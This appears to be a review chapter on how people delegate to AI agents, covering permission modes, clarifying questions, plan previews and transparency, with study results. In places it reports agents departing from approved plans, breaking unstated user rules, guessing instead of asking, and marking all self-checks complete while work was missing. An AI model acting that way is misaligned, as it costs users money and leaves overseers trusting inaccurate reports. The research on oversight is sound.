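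- Answer verification: the user can check the steps behind a result or ask follow-up questions.
- Memory: the system can turn a finished job into a saved plan.
- Multitasking: the user can run several jobs at once and see which ones need input.

A saved plan is the closest of these to a play. The manager could attach this year's booking plan to next year's request, and each step would still show who does it. The steps are ordinary sentences, so users can easily read and edit them. But a language model interprets them, whereas Miller's prototype had a planner that could check whether the aircraft had enough fuel for a mission.

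Scerri and colleagues calculated when to hand over a decision, whereas Magentic-UI relies on a one-paragraph description of the user in English. The Orchestrator reads this along with a description of each agent. The user's description allows the Orchestrator to ask the user to clarify the task, or to help when it is stuck, but only after it has done its best with the other agents. The Magentic-UI researchers chose this wording through informal testing because they had no reliable data on when an interruption was worthwhile.

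### How much a user's help added

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions may require web browsing, reading files or writing code. A language model without tools played the user. It was either a stronger model than the one running the agents, or the same model with a human-written plan for solving each question. The simulated user commented on the agent's plan, helped when asked, and gave an answer if the agent had none.

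| Condition | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | None |
| User with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| User with a written solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

With the better-informed user, accuracy rose by 21.6 percentage points, but the agent asked for help on only 10% of questions, so those requests can't account for most of the gain. Apart from chance, the rest came from comments on the plan and from the 18% of questions for which the user supplied the final answer in the agent's place.

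The researchers consider these results a lower bound on the value of human help, since a real person can step in at any time. That seems too generous, because few real users would have a written solution to every question. The tests also date from April and May 2025. By July, the best system on a separate set of GAIA questions scored 80% without help, leaving much less for a user to add.

The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing the prices of aquarium passes. Nine expected to use such a system to gather information and then make the final decision themselves. Miller's account of delegation requires supervisors to know their subordinates' abilities, but most participants were unsure what the system could do and found out by trial and error.

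### Delegation settings in products

Users delegate work to coding agents by setting permissions. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the user chooses a mode that determines how much the agent does without asking. One mode lets it edit files freely, and another lets it take almost any action. Users can switch modes during a session with a keyboard shortcut. They can also add rules that allow or block particular tools. The blocking rules apply in every mode and correspond to the "things to avoid" in Miller's list.

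Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has two separate controls. A sandbox, which is a restricted environment for running software, limits what the agent can do, and an approval policy determines when it must ask for permission. Under one policy, the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going outside it. The user can also have a second agent review many of those requests.

Users may delegate more than they intend to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. Only 5% of users allowed every command, but another 43% allowed programs such as Python. That means allowing almost as much, because a Python script can run nearly any other command.

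Many teams also write standing instructions in a text file that the agent reads when it starts work. *OpenAI Codex CLI guide 2026*, an independent guide, describes AGENTS.md, an open standard for such files that both Codex and Claude Code can use. The manager could write a similar file for travel, with lines such as "Never book a connection of less than an hour" and "Ask me before changing anyone's dates". The file would serve as a working agreement, but it would be less dependable than a permission rule, because the model may fail to follow an instruction, while the software around the model can block a forbidden action.

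### How much is negotiated

The most common way to divide the work is to let the user set rules or edit a plan, which all of these systems do. Agents also ask for help or permission, but for limited reasons. Codex may ask because it has reached the limits of its sandbox, and Magentic-UI because its agents are stuck. Scerri and colleagues compared how well the person and the agent would do the next step, but neither of these reasons involves that comparison, so an agent that is confidently wrong may never ask.

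People and agents less often propose a new division of labor midway through a task. Magentic-UI comes closest, because its Orchestrator can respond to a problem by drafting a new plan, with different assignments, for the user to approve. The user can also change the remaining steps, although this had mixed results in the study. One participant complained that the system "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted a third option besides accepting or refusing when an approval request appeared.

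Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan gives users a chance to change how work is divided between them and the agent, although the figures don't measure how often they do so.

The earlier systems also involved little negotiation. Miller's planner could report that a mission was impossible, but the operator kept authority over the plan. The assistants in California passed decisions back and forth according to their own calculations, within limits their users had set. Klein and colleagues had asked for more, wanting a machine's goals to be open to negotiation.

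Suppose the conference hotel offers a group discount only by phone. The agent could suggest that the manager call while it books the flights. A language model can easily write that suggestion, but Magentic-UI's instructions would have the agent first try to get the room without the manager, and it might book one online at full price.

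## Agreeing on the goal: common ground and clarifying questions

A person and an agent can divide a job sensibly and still disagree about its purpose. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) imagine a user who asks an agent to plan a business trip and gives it the destination, preferred airlines and meeting times. The agent instead plans a vacation with scenic layovers, guided tours and a luxury resort far from the meetings.

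People avoid many such mistakes by checking that they understand each other as they talk. Psychologists call this process grounding and its result common ground.

### Understanding well enough

Clark and Schaefer (1989) argued in *Contributing to Discourse* that to contribute to a conversation, a speaker must say the right sentence at the right time and work with the listener to establish that the listener has understood. If one person suggests meeting on Friday, for example, the other might nod, repeat the day or ask which Friday.

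Understanding is never perfect, so people need a point at which to stop checking. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call this point the grounding criterion. People reach it when both sides believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The amount of evidence they need depends on what is at stake. In Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, a man will want strong evidence that his friend has understood him if he really hates being stood up in public. By the same reasoning, an agent can start looking for hotels with little idea of the manager's taste, but it should be surer of the travel dates before it buys a nonrefundable ticket.

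Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, count three acts that help to build common ground:

- A clarifying question heads off a misunderstanding of something already said: "Do you mean this Friday or next Friday?"
- An acknowledgment signals understanding: "I see."
- A follow-up question asks for more, which implies that the listener has understood so far: "Will you need a car there?"

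They relay a simple test for telling the two kinds of question apart. If "OK" sounds awkward in front of a question, the question is probably a clarifying one. When these acts fail or nobody performs them, people have to correct each other, rephrase or start again.

### Twelve things to communicate

Bansal and colleagues used grounding to work out what a user and an agent need to communicate. They list twelve challenges, which the table applies to the travel booking.

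| Direction | What they need to settle | In the travel booking |
|---|---|---|
| User to agent | What the agent should achieve | Four people at a conference, within $6,000 |
| | Which preferences it should respect | Shorter flights or cheaper ones |
| | What it should do differently next time | No more 6 a.m. departures |
| Agent to user | What it can do | It can book online but can't phone the hotel |
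| | What it is about to do | Buy four nonrefundable tickets |
| | What it is doing now | Comparing hotels, with two tickets bought |
| | Whether there were side effects | It opened a credit card account to get a discount |
| | Whether it achieved the goal | Four confirmations with the right names and dates |
| Both | How the user can verify its behavior | A link to each fare it compared |
| | How it can behave consistently | The same request produces a similar itinerary next year |
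| | How much detail to give | One summary instead of forty messages |
| | Which past interactions matter | Last year's complaint about the hotel, but not last year's dates |

The list is a useful checklist for designers, but it is based on the researchers' experience of building agents and on earlier literature, not on a study of which failures are most common. Some of the items also conflict. An email assistant that asks about tone and length every time will respect the user's preferences, but it will ask for far too much detail. The agent can often find the answer in information it already has. If a user asks for papers by "Peter Clark", the agent could pick the Peter Clark whom the user has cited before.

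Clarifying questions mainly help with the first two items, the goal and the preferences.

### How often chatbots ask

To compare models with people, Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write its own message from the same conversation history. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. Teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8% of their messages and the model in 0.6%. In the other two collections, the model never asked one.

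Those were simulations with a model from 2023. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined logs of real chatbot conversations from Bing Chat and a public collection called WildChat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant.

| | Chatbot logs | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
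| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| User's follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistant's turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User's turns that correct a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |

The researchers report that models clarify a third as often as humans, but the humans in that comparison are the chatbots' own users. The people who played assistants clarified no more often than the models did. The users they helped also had much less to correct than the chatbots' users, perhaps partly because the tasks differed. The researchers acknowledge that this difference in tasks makes direct comparison difficult. The differences in follow-ups and excess detail are better evidence that chatbots skip grounding.

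Early misunderstandings also predicted later ones. In WildChat, the chance that a user's first turn signaled a problem was 0.12, but after one such turn, the chance that the next would too was 0.30. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. A vague request or a demanding user could produce both misunderstandings, so one may not cause the other. An agent that has just been corrected still has good reason to check its other assumptions.

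Shaikh and colleagues then built a test, RIFTS, from requests that seemed likely to need a clarifying question and others that did not. Models available in early 2025 responded correctly 96% of the time when no question was needed, but only 2% of the time when one was. The researchers trained a small model to predict trouble from the user's first message. Its predictions were only modestly better than chance, but when the researchers used them to prompt another small model to ask questions, that model scored 54%, against an average of 23% for unmodified models. The test somewhat favors this method, because the researchers had used similar predictors to choose the requests.

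### Whether agents notice what is missing

A chatbot that guesses wrong about a user's request usually gives a bad answer, but an agent may spend money acting on the guess. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested coding agents on software problems with details removed. The models struggled to tell incomplete requests from complete ones, but they performed up to 74% better when they interacted with the user than when they didn't.

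Two benchmarks show how much agents can gain by asking questions and how much they still miss. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based 100 tasks on real freelance software jobs worth at least $4,000 each, and told agents to question a simulated client before starting. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) let agents decide when to ask. Each of the 300 tasks had three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick.

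| Test | Model | Success without asking | Success when it could ask | Success with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software (Li and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Database queries (Trinh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 39% | 91% |
| Code repair (Trinh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 9% | 69% |

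For the second benchmark, Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never pass by guessing, and an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. Many gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss some important ones.

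*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested whether phone agents could tell when to ask the user for information and when to look it up. The agents received a record of the user's past activity, which might reveal a favorite restaurant but not the size of tonight's party. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 92% of the required actions but got everything right on only 48% of tasks. No agent asked for more than 44% of the information that only the user could supply, and between 23% and 40% of the agents' requests were unnecessary or repeated.

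In one case, a user asked for a round trip without giving dates. The agent never treated the dates as a choice to make, so it booked the ones the app had already filled in. In other cases, a model mentioned asking the user in its reasoning text but then guessed anyway.

Ning and colleagues added a separate step for asking questions before the work began. With it, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for 85% of the information it needed from the user, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. But it did not get better at choosing what to ask, since the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%.

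Missing constraints are especially hard to notice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with four harnesses on 48 tasks, removing or blurring the goal, the context or the constraints. Agents often got stuck when the goal was unclear. Without the constraints, they finished 78% of tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule the user had not stated.

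Suppose the manager's company caps hotel rooms at $200 a night and the manager forgets to mention it. The agent can book the $220 rooms without hitting an obstacle that would prompt a question. Huang and colleagues estimated that if agents received the information they had asked for, their success rate would rise by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 points when the constraints were missing.

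### How questions affect the people who answer them

Most of these benchmarks use a simulated user who answers immediately and never gets tired or annoyed. Some make clarification even easier. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent shopping online only has to flag a request as ambiguous to receive the complete original request. Such tests can measure whether an agent notices missing information, but not how a question changes the user's behavior.

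Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied this with 180 people, who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as planning a trip to New York or buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three recommendations that the researchers had prepared, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, a buyer might be able to install the recommended smart lock themselves, but it would arrive after the deadline.

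| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. They accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% otherwise. If the agent asks the manager whether to favor shorter flights, the manager may be less likely to notice that the short flight lands after the opening session.

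Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences, while the other group received options chosen at random. The study can't separate the effect of a better match from the effect of the conversation. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people might check more carefully with their own money. Participants did not mind the questions and rated them about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. Counting only the time and annoyance of answering would therefore miss the risk that questions lead people to accept suggestions too readily. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system run extra checks on the topics it has asked about.

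### A rule for when to ask

An agent should ask a clarifying question when risking a wrong guess would, on average, cause more trouble than asking. Around 2000, Eric Horvitz and Tim Paek applied this kind of reasoning to clarification in spoken dialogue systems, and Shaikh and colleagues suggest similar methods for language models.

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and $q$ the cost of asking, including the user's time and any delay. Guessing costs $pL$ on average. If the answer settles the matter, asking costs $q$, so the agent should ask when

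$$pL > q$$

An answer doesn't always settle the matter. Li and colleagues found that models still misunderstood 3% to 6% of the requirements that the simulated client had fully explained. If a chance $r$ of a mistake remains after the answer, asking saves only $(p-r)L$. The study by Zheng and colleagues suggests another cost, $d$, for mistakes that the user would otherwise have caught. The fuller rule is to ask when

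$$(p-r)L > q + d$$

The simple version is enough for the travel booking. As before, asking takes $5 worth of the manager's time, and paying the conference fees out of the $6,000 would put the trip $440 over budget. The chances of a wrong guess are invented too.

| Question | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Average loss from guessing | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the $6,000 cover the conference fees? | 25% | $440 | $110 | Yes |
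| Is everyone leaving from the same airport? | 2% | $650 | $13 | Yes |
| Aisle or window seats? | 50% | $4 | $2 | No |

The agent is least certain about the seats, but that question alone isn't worth interrupting the manager. It should ask about the airport, even though it is 98% sure of the answer. Most of the $5 cost comes from the interruption itself, so a second question in the same message might cost only $1. It would then make sense to ask about the seats too.

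The rule depends on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty. Suppose the model puts the chance that the budget covers the fees at 1% instead of 25%. It calculates an average loss of $4.40, less than the $5 cost of asking, and buys the tickets. It has followed the rule, but its guess costs $110 on average, or $105 more than asking. The agent that accepted the app's travel dates had a worse problem because it never recognized that there was a choice. Its estimate of $p$ was in effect zero, so it would not have asked however much a wrong guess cost.

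Trinh and colleagues identified confident wrong beliefs as one of the main reasons agents fail to seek help. Giving an agent more background information doesn't necessarily solve this. When Ning and colleagues gave one model the user's full history instead of none, the share of necessary questions it asked fell from 34% to 21%.

Overestimating uncertainty is cheaper in any one case than underestimating it, since an unnecessary question about the airport costs at most $5. But dozens of such questions would cost more than the agent saves. For decisions that are expensive and easy to foresee, a developer doesn't have to rely on the model's estimate. Ordinary software could block any ticket purchase until the manager has confirmed the dates, the departure airports and what the budget covers. This check wouldn't catch a gap nobody had thought of, such as the company's limit on hotel prices.

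### Why training may discourage questions

Developers train language models to follow instructions and then, usually, to produce responses that people prefer. Both steps could favor an immediate answer over a clarifying question. Shaikh and colleagues tested this in 2023 and concluded that instruction training did not improve grounding and that preference training reduced it.

The detailed results are less clear-cut. In the emotional-support conversations, preference training reduced one model's follow-up questions from 20% of messages to 16%, but its acknowledgments rose from 12% to 19% and its clarifying questions stayed below 1%. Its use of all three acts matched the human supporters' less closely after the training, although the differences were within the margin of error. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more was a poor substitute for better judgment, because it raised follow-ups from 11% of messages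 to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%.

Benchmarks may add to the problem by giving a lucky guess the same score as a well-informed choice. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests web agents on requests that refer to first-person images, and its reviewers examined successful runs on ambiguous requests. For three of the models, 55 of 64 successes came from picking an item while at least two interpretations were still possible. Only three of the 64 successes followed an answer from the user. A developer who selects models by success rate alone would see no reason to prefer one that asks clarifying questions.

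An agent's harness, as well as its training, can affect how often it asks for clarification. Huang and colleagues found that agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 27% of underspecified runs, compared with 9% to 11% for the other three harnesses. The models were the same, so a developer who can't retrain a model may still be able to change how often it asks by changing the harness.

Training can also improve the questions an agent asks. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward that combines the share of gaps the agent asks about with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that asked 50 questions to find four of five gaps would score only about 15%, so asking about everything would not earn a high score. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database work and software engineering.

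## Showing the plan before acting

Previewing a plan can catch mistakes that clarifying questions miss, because an agent can ask only about gaps it has noticed. For example, the agent may never ask about the company's $200 limit on hotel rooms, but the manager might remember the limit on seeing "Book four rooms at $220 a night" in the plan.

A preview also makes corrections easy. The agent that ignored connecting flights cost the manager $240. A plan that began "Compare direct flights" would have exposed the problem, and the manager could have fixed it by changing "direct" to "all". Once the manager accepts a plan, they also know what to expect, so a fifth ticket or a different hotel would stand out.

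Klein and colleagues wanted agents to make their intentions obvious, but also wanted planning software to treat every plan as tentative. Designers therefore have to decide how strictly an agent should follow its plan.

### Fixed plans and changing plans

A fixed plan makes the agent's work easy to check, because a reviewer can compare the work directly with the plan. But the agent can't adapt the plan to what it learns. If the conference hotel is full, an agent with a fixed plan must stop, while one that revises its plan can pick another hotel, perhaps one the manager would never have accepted. As a compromise, the agent could revise its searches freely but show the plan again whenever a change affects a purchase.

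A useful preview would show the details the manager cares about, such as the dates, the prices and which bookings are refundable. "Book travel for four" leaves these out, and a list of forty web pages to visit makes them hard to find. Designers also choose whether the user can only approve the plan or can comment on it, edit it and reorder its steps, as Magentic-UI allows.

Several coding agents have a dedicated plan mode. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes this mode in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agent reads the relevant code, traces how its parts connect, and drafts a plan of which files to change and how. Before the agent changes any code, the developer can ask for revisions and, in some tools, edit the plan directly. In the coding tools Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit, the agent writes a specification, a technical plan and a task list instead of a single plan, and the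 developer reviews each document before the agent writes the next.

### An experiment with six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people benefit from editing an agent's plan, supervising its work, or both. The study analyzed results from 248 people recruited online, after excluding those who failed attention checks or wrote unusually poor plans. Each person used an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo for six tasks in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan with up to three levels of numbered steps, then turned each top-level step into a single action, such as a bank transfer.

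The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Another could supervise execution by approving each action, giving feedback or choosing a different action. A third group could do both, and the fourth had to accept whatever the agent planned and did.

The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the outcome was correct. They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan and the execution to produce a correct outcome, and how confident they were. Questionnaires at the end measured workload and general trust in the agent.

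| Task | Original plan's rating | Rating in the groups that could edit | Correct with no involvement | Correct with plan editing | Correct with supervised execution | Correct with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
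| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book return flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Overall, user involvement did not significantly change how often the agent succeeded. Editing the plan clearly improved success on the currency exchanges and clearly reduced it on the alarms. Supervising execution made a clear difference only for the trip to Japan, where the plan was good but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

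People who could edit the plan also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who supervised execution reported more effort. Each kind of involvement reduced people's confidence in the stage they had worked on, but their general trust in the agent did not change significantly. Despite their lower confidence, the groups that could edit were no better at deciding which plans to trust.

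### Why flawed plans looked right

Among people who could not edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the flawed plans, the same share that trusted the good ones.

He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were plausible. They had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. The currency plan, for example, put both exchanges in one step. That reads well in English, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one exchange. The tutorial had explained the rule, but participants had to remember it and notice that it applied. One participant said they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

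The plan ratings also did not reliably predict the outcome. The researchers rated the credit card plan as flawed, yet the agent succeeded with it 78% of the time without help. They gave the Japan plan the top rating, and it almost always failed. Across all groups, about a third of the attempts with a top-rated plan failed, usually because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or did not produce a valid action. To predict the outcome, a user would have needed to know how the agent turned steps into actions, which the plan did not show.

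Editing sometimes made good plans worse. Some decline in ratings was likely because plans with the highest rating could not score any higher, but the drop in correctly set alarms shows that some edits did real damage. The editing tools may have contributed. Participants deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added or split them. Deleting a step also removed everything nested under it, so someone trying to tidy up the alarm plan could easily have deleted an alarm time that the agent needed. Some participants found the plans too detailed, and some wanted an undo button.

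Newer models have long superseded GPT-3.5-turbo, so the success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. How hard it is to judge a plan by its appearance probably depends less on the model. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to spot.

People are also poor judges of which plans will help them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, had 126 people answer math and trivia questions by following plans that language models had written. Participants first chose which of two plans looked more helpful, then received one at random. They picked the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to choose shorter plans and plans that resembled the question, but neither feature predicted success. Participants carried out the steps themselves, so the study doesn't show how well people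 judge plans for an agent, but it suggests that developers shouldn't choose a preview format just because users like it.

### Revising the plan during the work

Participants in the six-task experiment could not change a plan once the agent had started. One suggested instead a cycle of planning, testing, observing the result and returning to planning. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that works this way for academic researchers.

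Cocoa puts the agent inside a document editor. A researcher highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it. The researcher picks one, edits its steps and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. They can run the whole plan or pause after each step to correct the results, for instance by removing irrelevant papers. If they change a step so much that later ones no longer make sense, the agent rewrites those.

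Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa on questions from their own projects and compared it with a chatbot that used the same model, GPT-4o, and the same search tools. They edited 33% of Cocoa's steps and reassigned 17%. Their median rating for ease of steering was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chatbot. They found the two about equally useful and easy to use. The chatbot did not show an editable plan, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing a plan from the benefit of revising it during the work.

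In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely and developing arguments. One had the agent search the literature, added notes from interviews themselves, and then had the agent propose ideas based on both. Some participants also wanted to keep old steps after a revision, because their results could still be useful.

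### A plan designed for review

Developers often review plans quickly. When Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or went straight past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the changes or expected to check the code later. One said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes.

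Waypoint is meant to direct that limited attention to the parts of the plan that matter. Its plans list the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each, explain important decisions and rejected alternatives, and end every phase with specific checks. Technical details stay hidden until the developer opens them. The developer can comment on any part of the plan, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a check.

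Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with an ordinary plan mode. Half used Claude Code and half used Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without further help.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
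| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Developers felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did not score significantly better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. Their greater confidence may still have been reasonable, since the agents followed more of their requests. But the requests differed between the two systems, and with Waypoint the agent also had instructions to check its work and record evidence, so the plan format may not account for the whole difference.

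All 32 finished programs passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, but one lacked the web and mobile changes in the plan. The agent had stopped after finishing the server code, and the tests did not cover the interface, so only a comparison with the plan revealed the omission.

### When the plan stands in for the work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with them, watching them work, and reviewing the results. They put considerable effort into planning. Some broke jobs into small pieces or wrote part of the code themselves to show the agent what they meant. They rarely watched the agent work.

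Many users relied on shortcuts when they reviewed the result. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's output for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent more when they knew little about the subject. They also treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that what the agent did in between didn't matter to them.

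Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as practical responses to having too much to review, not laziness. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the study can't show how common the habit is. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect such habits to two known biases. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they are more likely to agree with a decision they see before forming their own.

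The shortcut works only if agents follow their plans. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and validate the fix. They scored how closely each run followed its plan:

$$\text{compliance} = (C \times O \times F)^{1/3}$$

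$C$ is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and $O$ is the share that it carried out in the right order. $F$ is 1 if the agent added no other kinds of phase and falls as it adds more. An agent that did only two of the four phases, in order and with no additions, would score (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. The score weights all phases equally, so skipping a formality lowers it as much as skipping the check that protected the budget.

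All four models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test that reproduces the bug when the problem was easy, while one of the DeepSeek models often wrote that test before looking at the code. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all the models fix more bugs. But some departures were useful. In several cases the agent wrote a faulty test because the plan required one, and it fixed the bug only when the researchers removed the plan. These plans came from the agent's built-in instructions, so the results may not apply to plans that an agent writes and a user approves.

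Even a small chance of departing from each step adds up. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the agent has a 5% chance of departing from each one, regardless of what happened before. The chance that the whole plan runs as shown is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If an agent follows each step of its plan as shown 95% of the time, and departures are independent, it will complete about 60% of ten-step plans and 36% of twenty-step plans unchanged. To complete 90% of ten-step plans unchanged, it could depart from only about 1% of steps. In practice, departures may cluster in difficult runs, which would leave more of the other runs unchanged.

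### Checks that reveal departures

The manager doesn't need to check every step, because many departures from the plan are harmless, such as looking for hotels before flights. But suppose four of the ten steps are ticket purchases. At the same 5% departure rate, all four go as planned about 81% of the time. If ordinary software compares each purchase with the plan before payment and stops nine out of ten departures, the chance that no departure gets through rises to about 98%.

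Each important step in a plan can have a check that doesn't rely on the agent's own account of its work:

| Step in the approved plan | Check | Departure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare direct and connecting flights | Look for both kinds of search in the log | The agent searched only for direct flights |
| Buy four tickets at up to $650 each | Compare names, dates and prices before payment | A wrong date or a more expensive fare |
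| Book four rooms with free cancellation | Read the terms in the hotel's confirmation | A nonrefundable room |
| Spend no more than $6,000 in total | Add up the charges before each new one | A purchase that would exceed the budget |

According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), some developers also test the plan before work starts. They ask an agent to look for weaknesses in it or have several agents work on it, since disagreements can expose a bad assumption. They also keep the plan visible to the agent during the work instead of relying on the agent to remember the original instructions.

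An agent's own checklist is useful but insufficient. In the Waypoint study, the agents marked as complete all 161 checks they could perform themselves and attached evidence to each, but two of the developers' requests were still missing or incomplete. Felder and colleagues recommend keeping the agent's report separate from any independent check. For the travel booking, the airline's confirmation is better evidence of a ticket than the agent's message that it bought one.

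## Showing what the agent is doing and why

After the manager approves a plan, the agent may work for a long time without asking anything. The manager still needs to see what it is doing, why, and how the job is likely to turn out. Army researchers sorted this information into three levels and tested them with simulated drones and robots. A language-model agent can supply all three levels, but it writes much of the information itself, and what it writes may not match what it did.

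### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, asked what an agent's display should show for each of the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and projecting.

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent considered.
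- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain the forecast is.

The word "level" is slightly misleading, because a display can leave out any one of the levels. An operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasoning.

Like NASA's researchers, Chen and colleagues wanted people's trust to match an agent's reliability, so they did not expect transparency to always increase trust. Human factors researchers distinguish two errors, disuse (rejecting good advice) and misuse (accepting bad advice).

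### Experiments with drones and robots

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles through 24 missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second. In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so participants had to notice when the agent's reasoning did not fit what they knew.

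*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews this experiment and several that followed. In one, participants watched for threats while keeping track of a small robot that carried a squad's supplies. In another, participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested route changes.

| Experiment | Displays compared | Best result | Workload | Trust |
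|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone plans | Level 1; levels 1 and 2; all three | Most accurate decisions with all three | No increase | Rose with transparency |
| Drone plans, second study | Levels 1 and 2; predictions added; uncertainty added | Most accurate decisions with uncertainty shown | No increase, but slower decisions | Mixed |
| Squad robot | Level 1; level 2 added; predictions added; uncertainty added | Best understanding of the robot with predictions shown | No difference | Highest with predictions shown |
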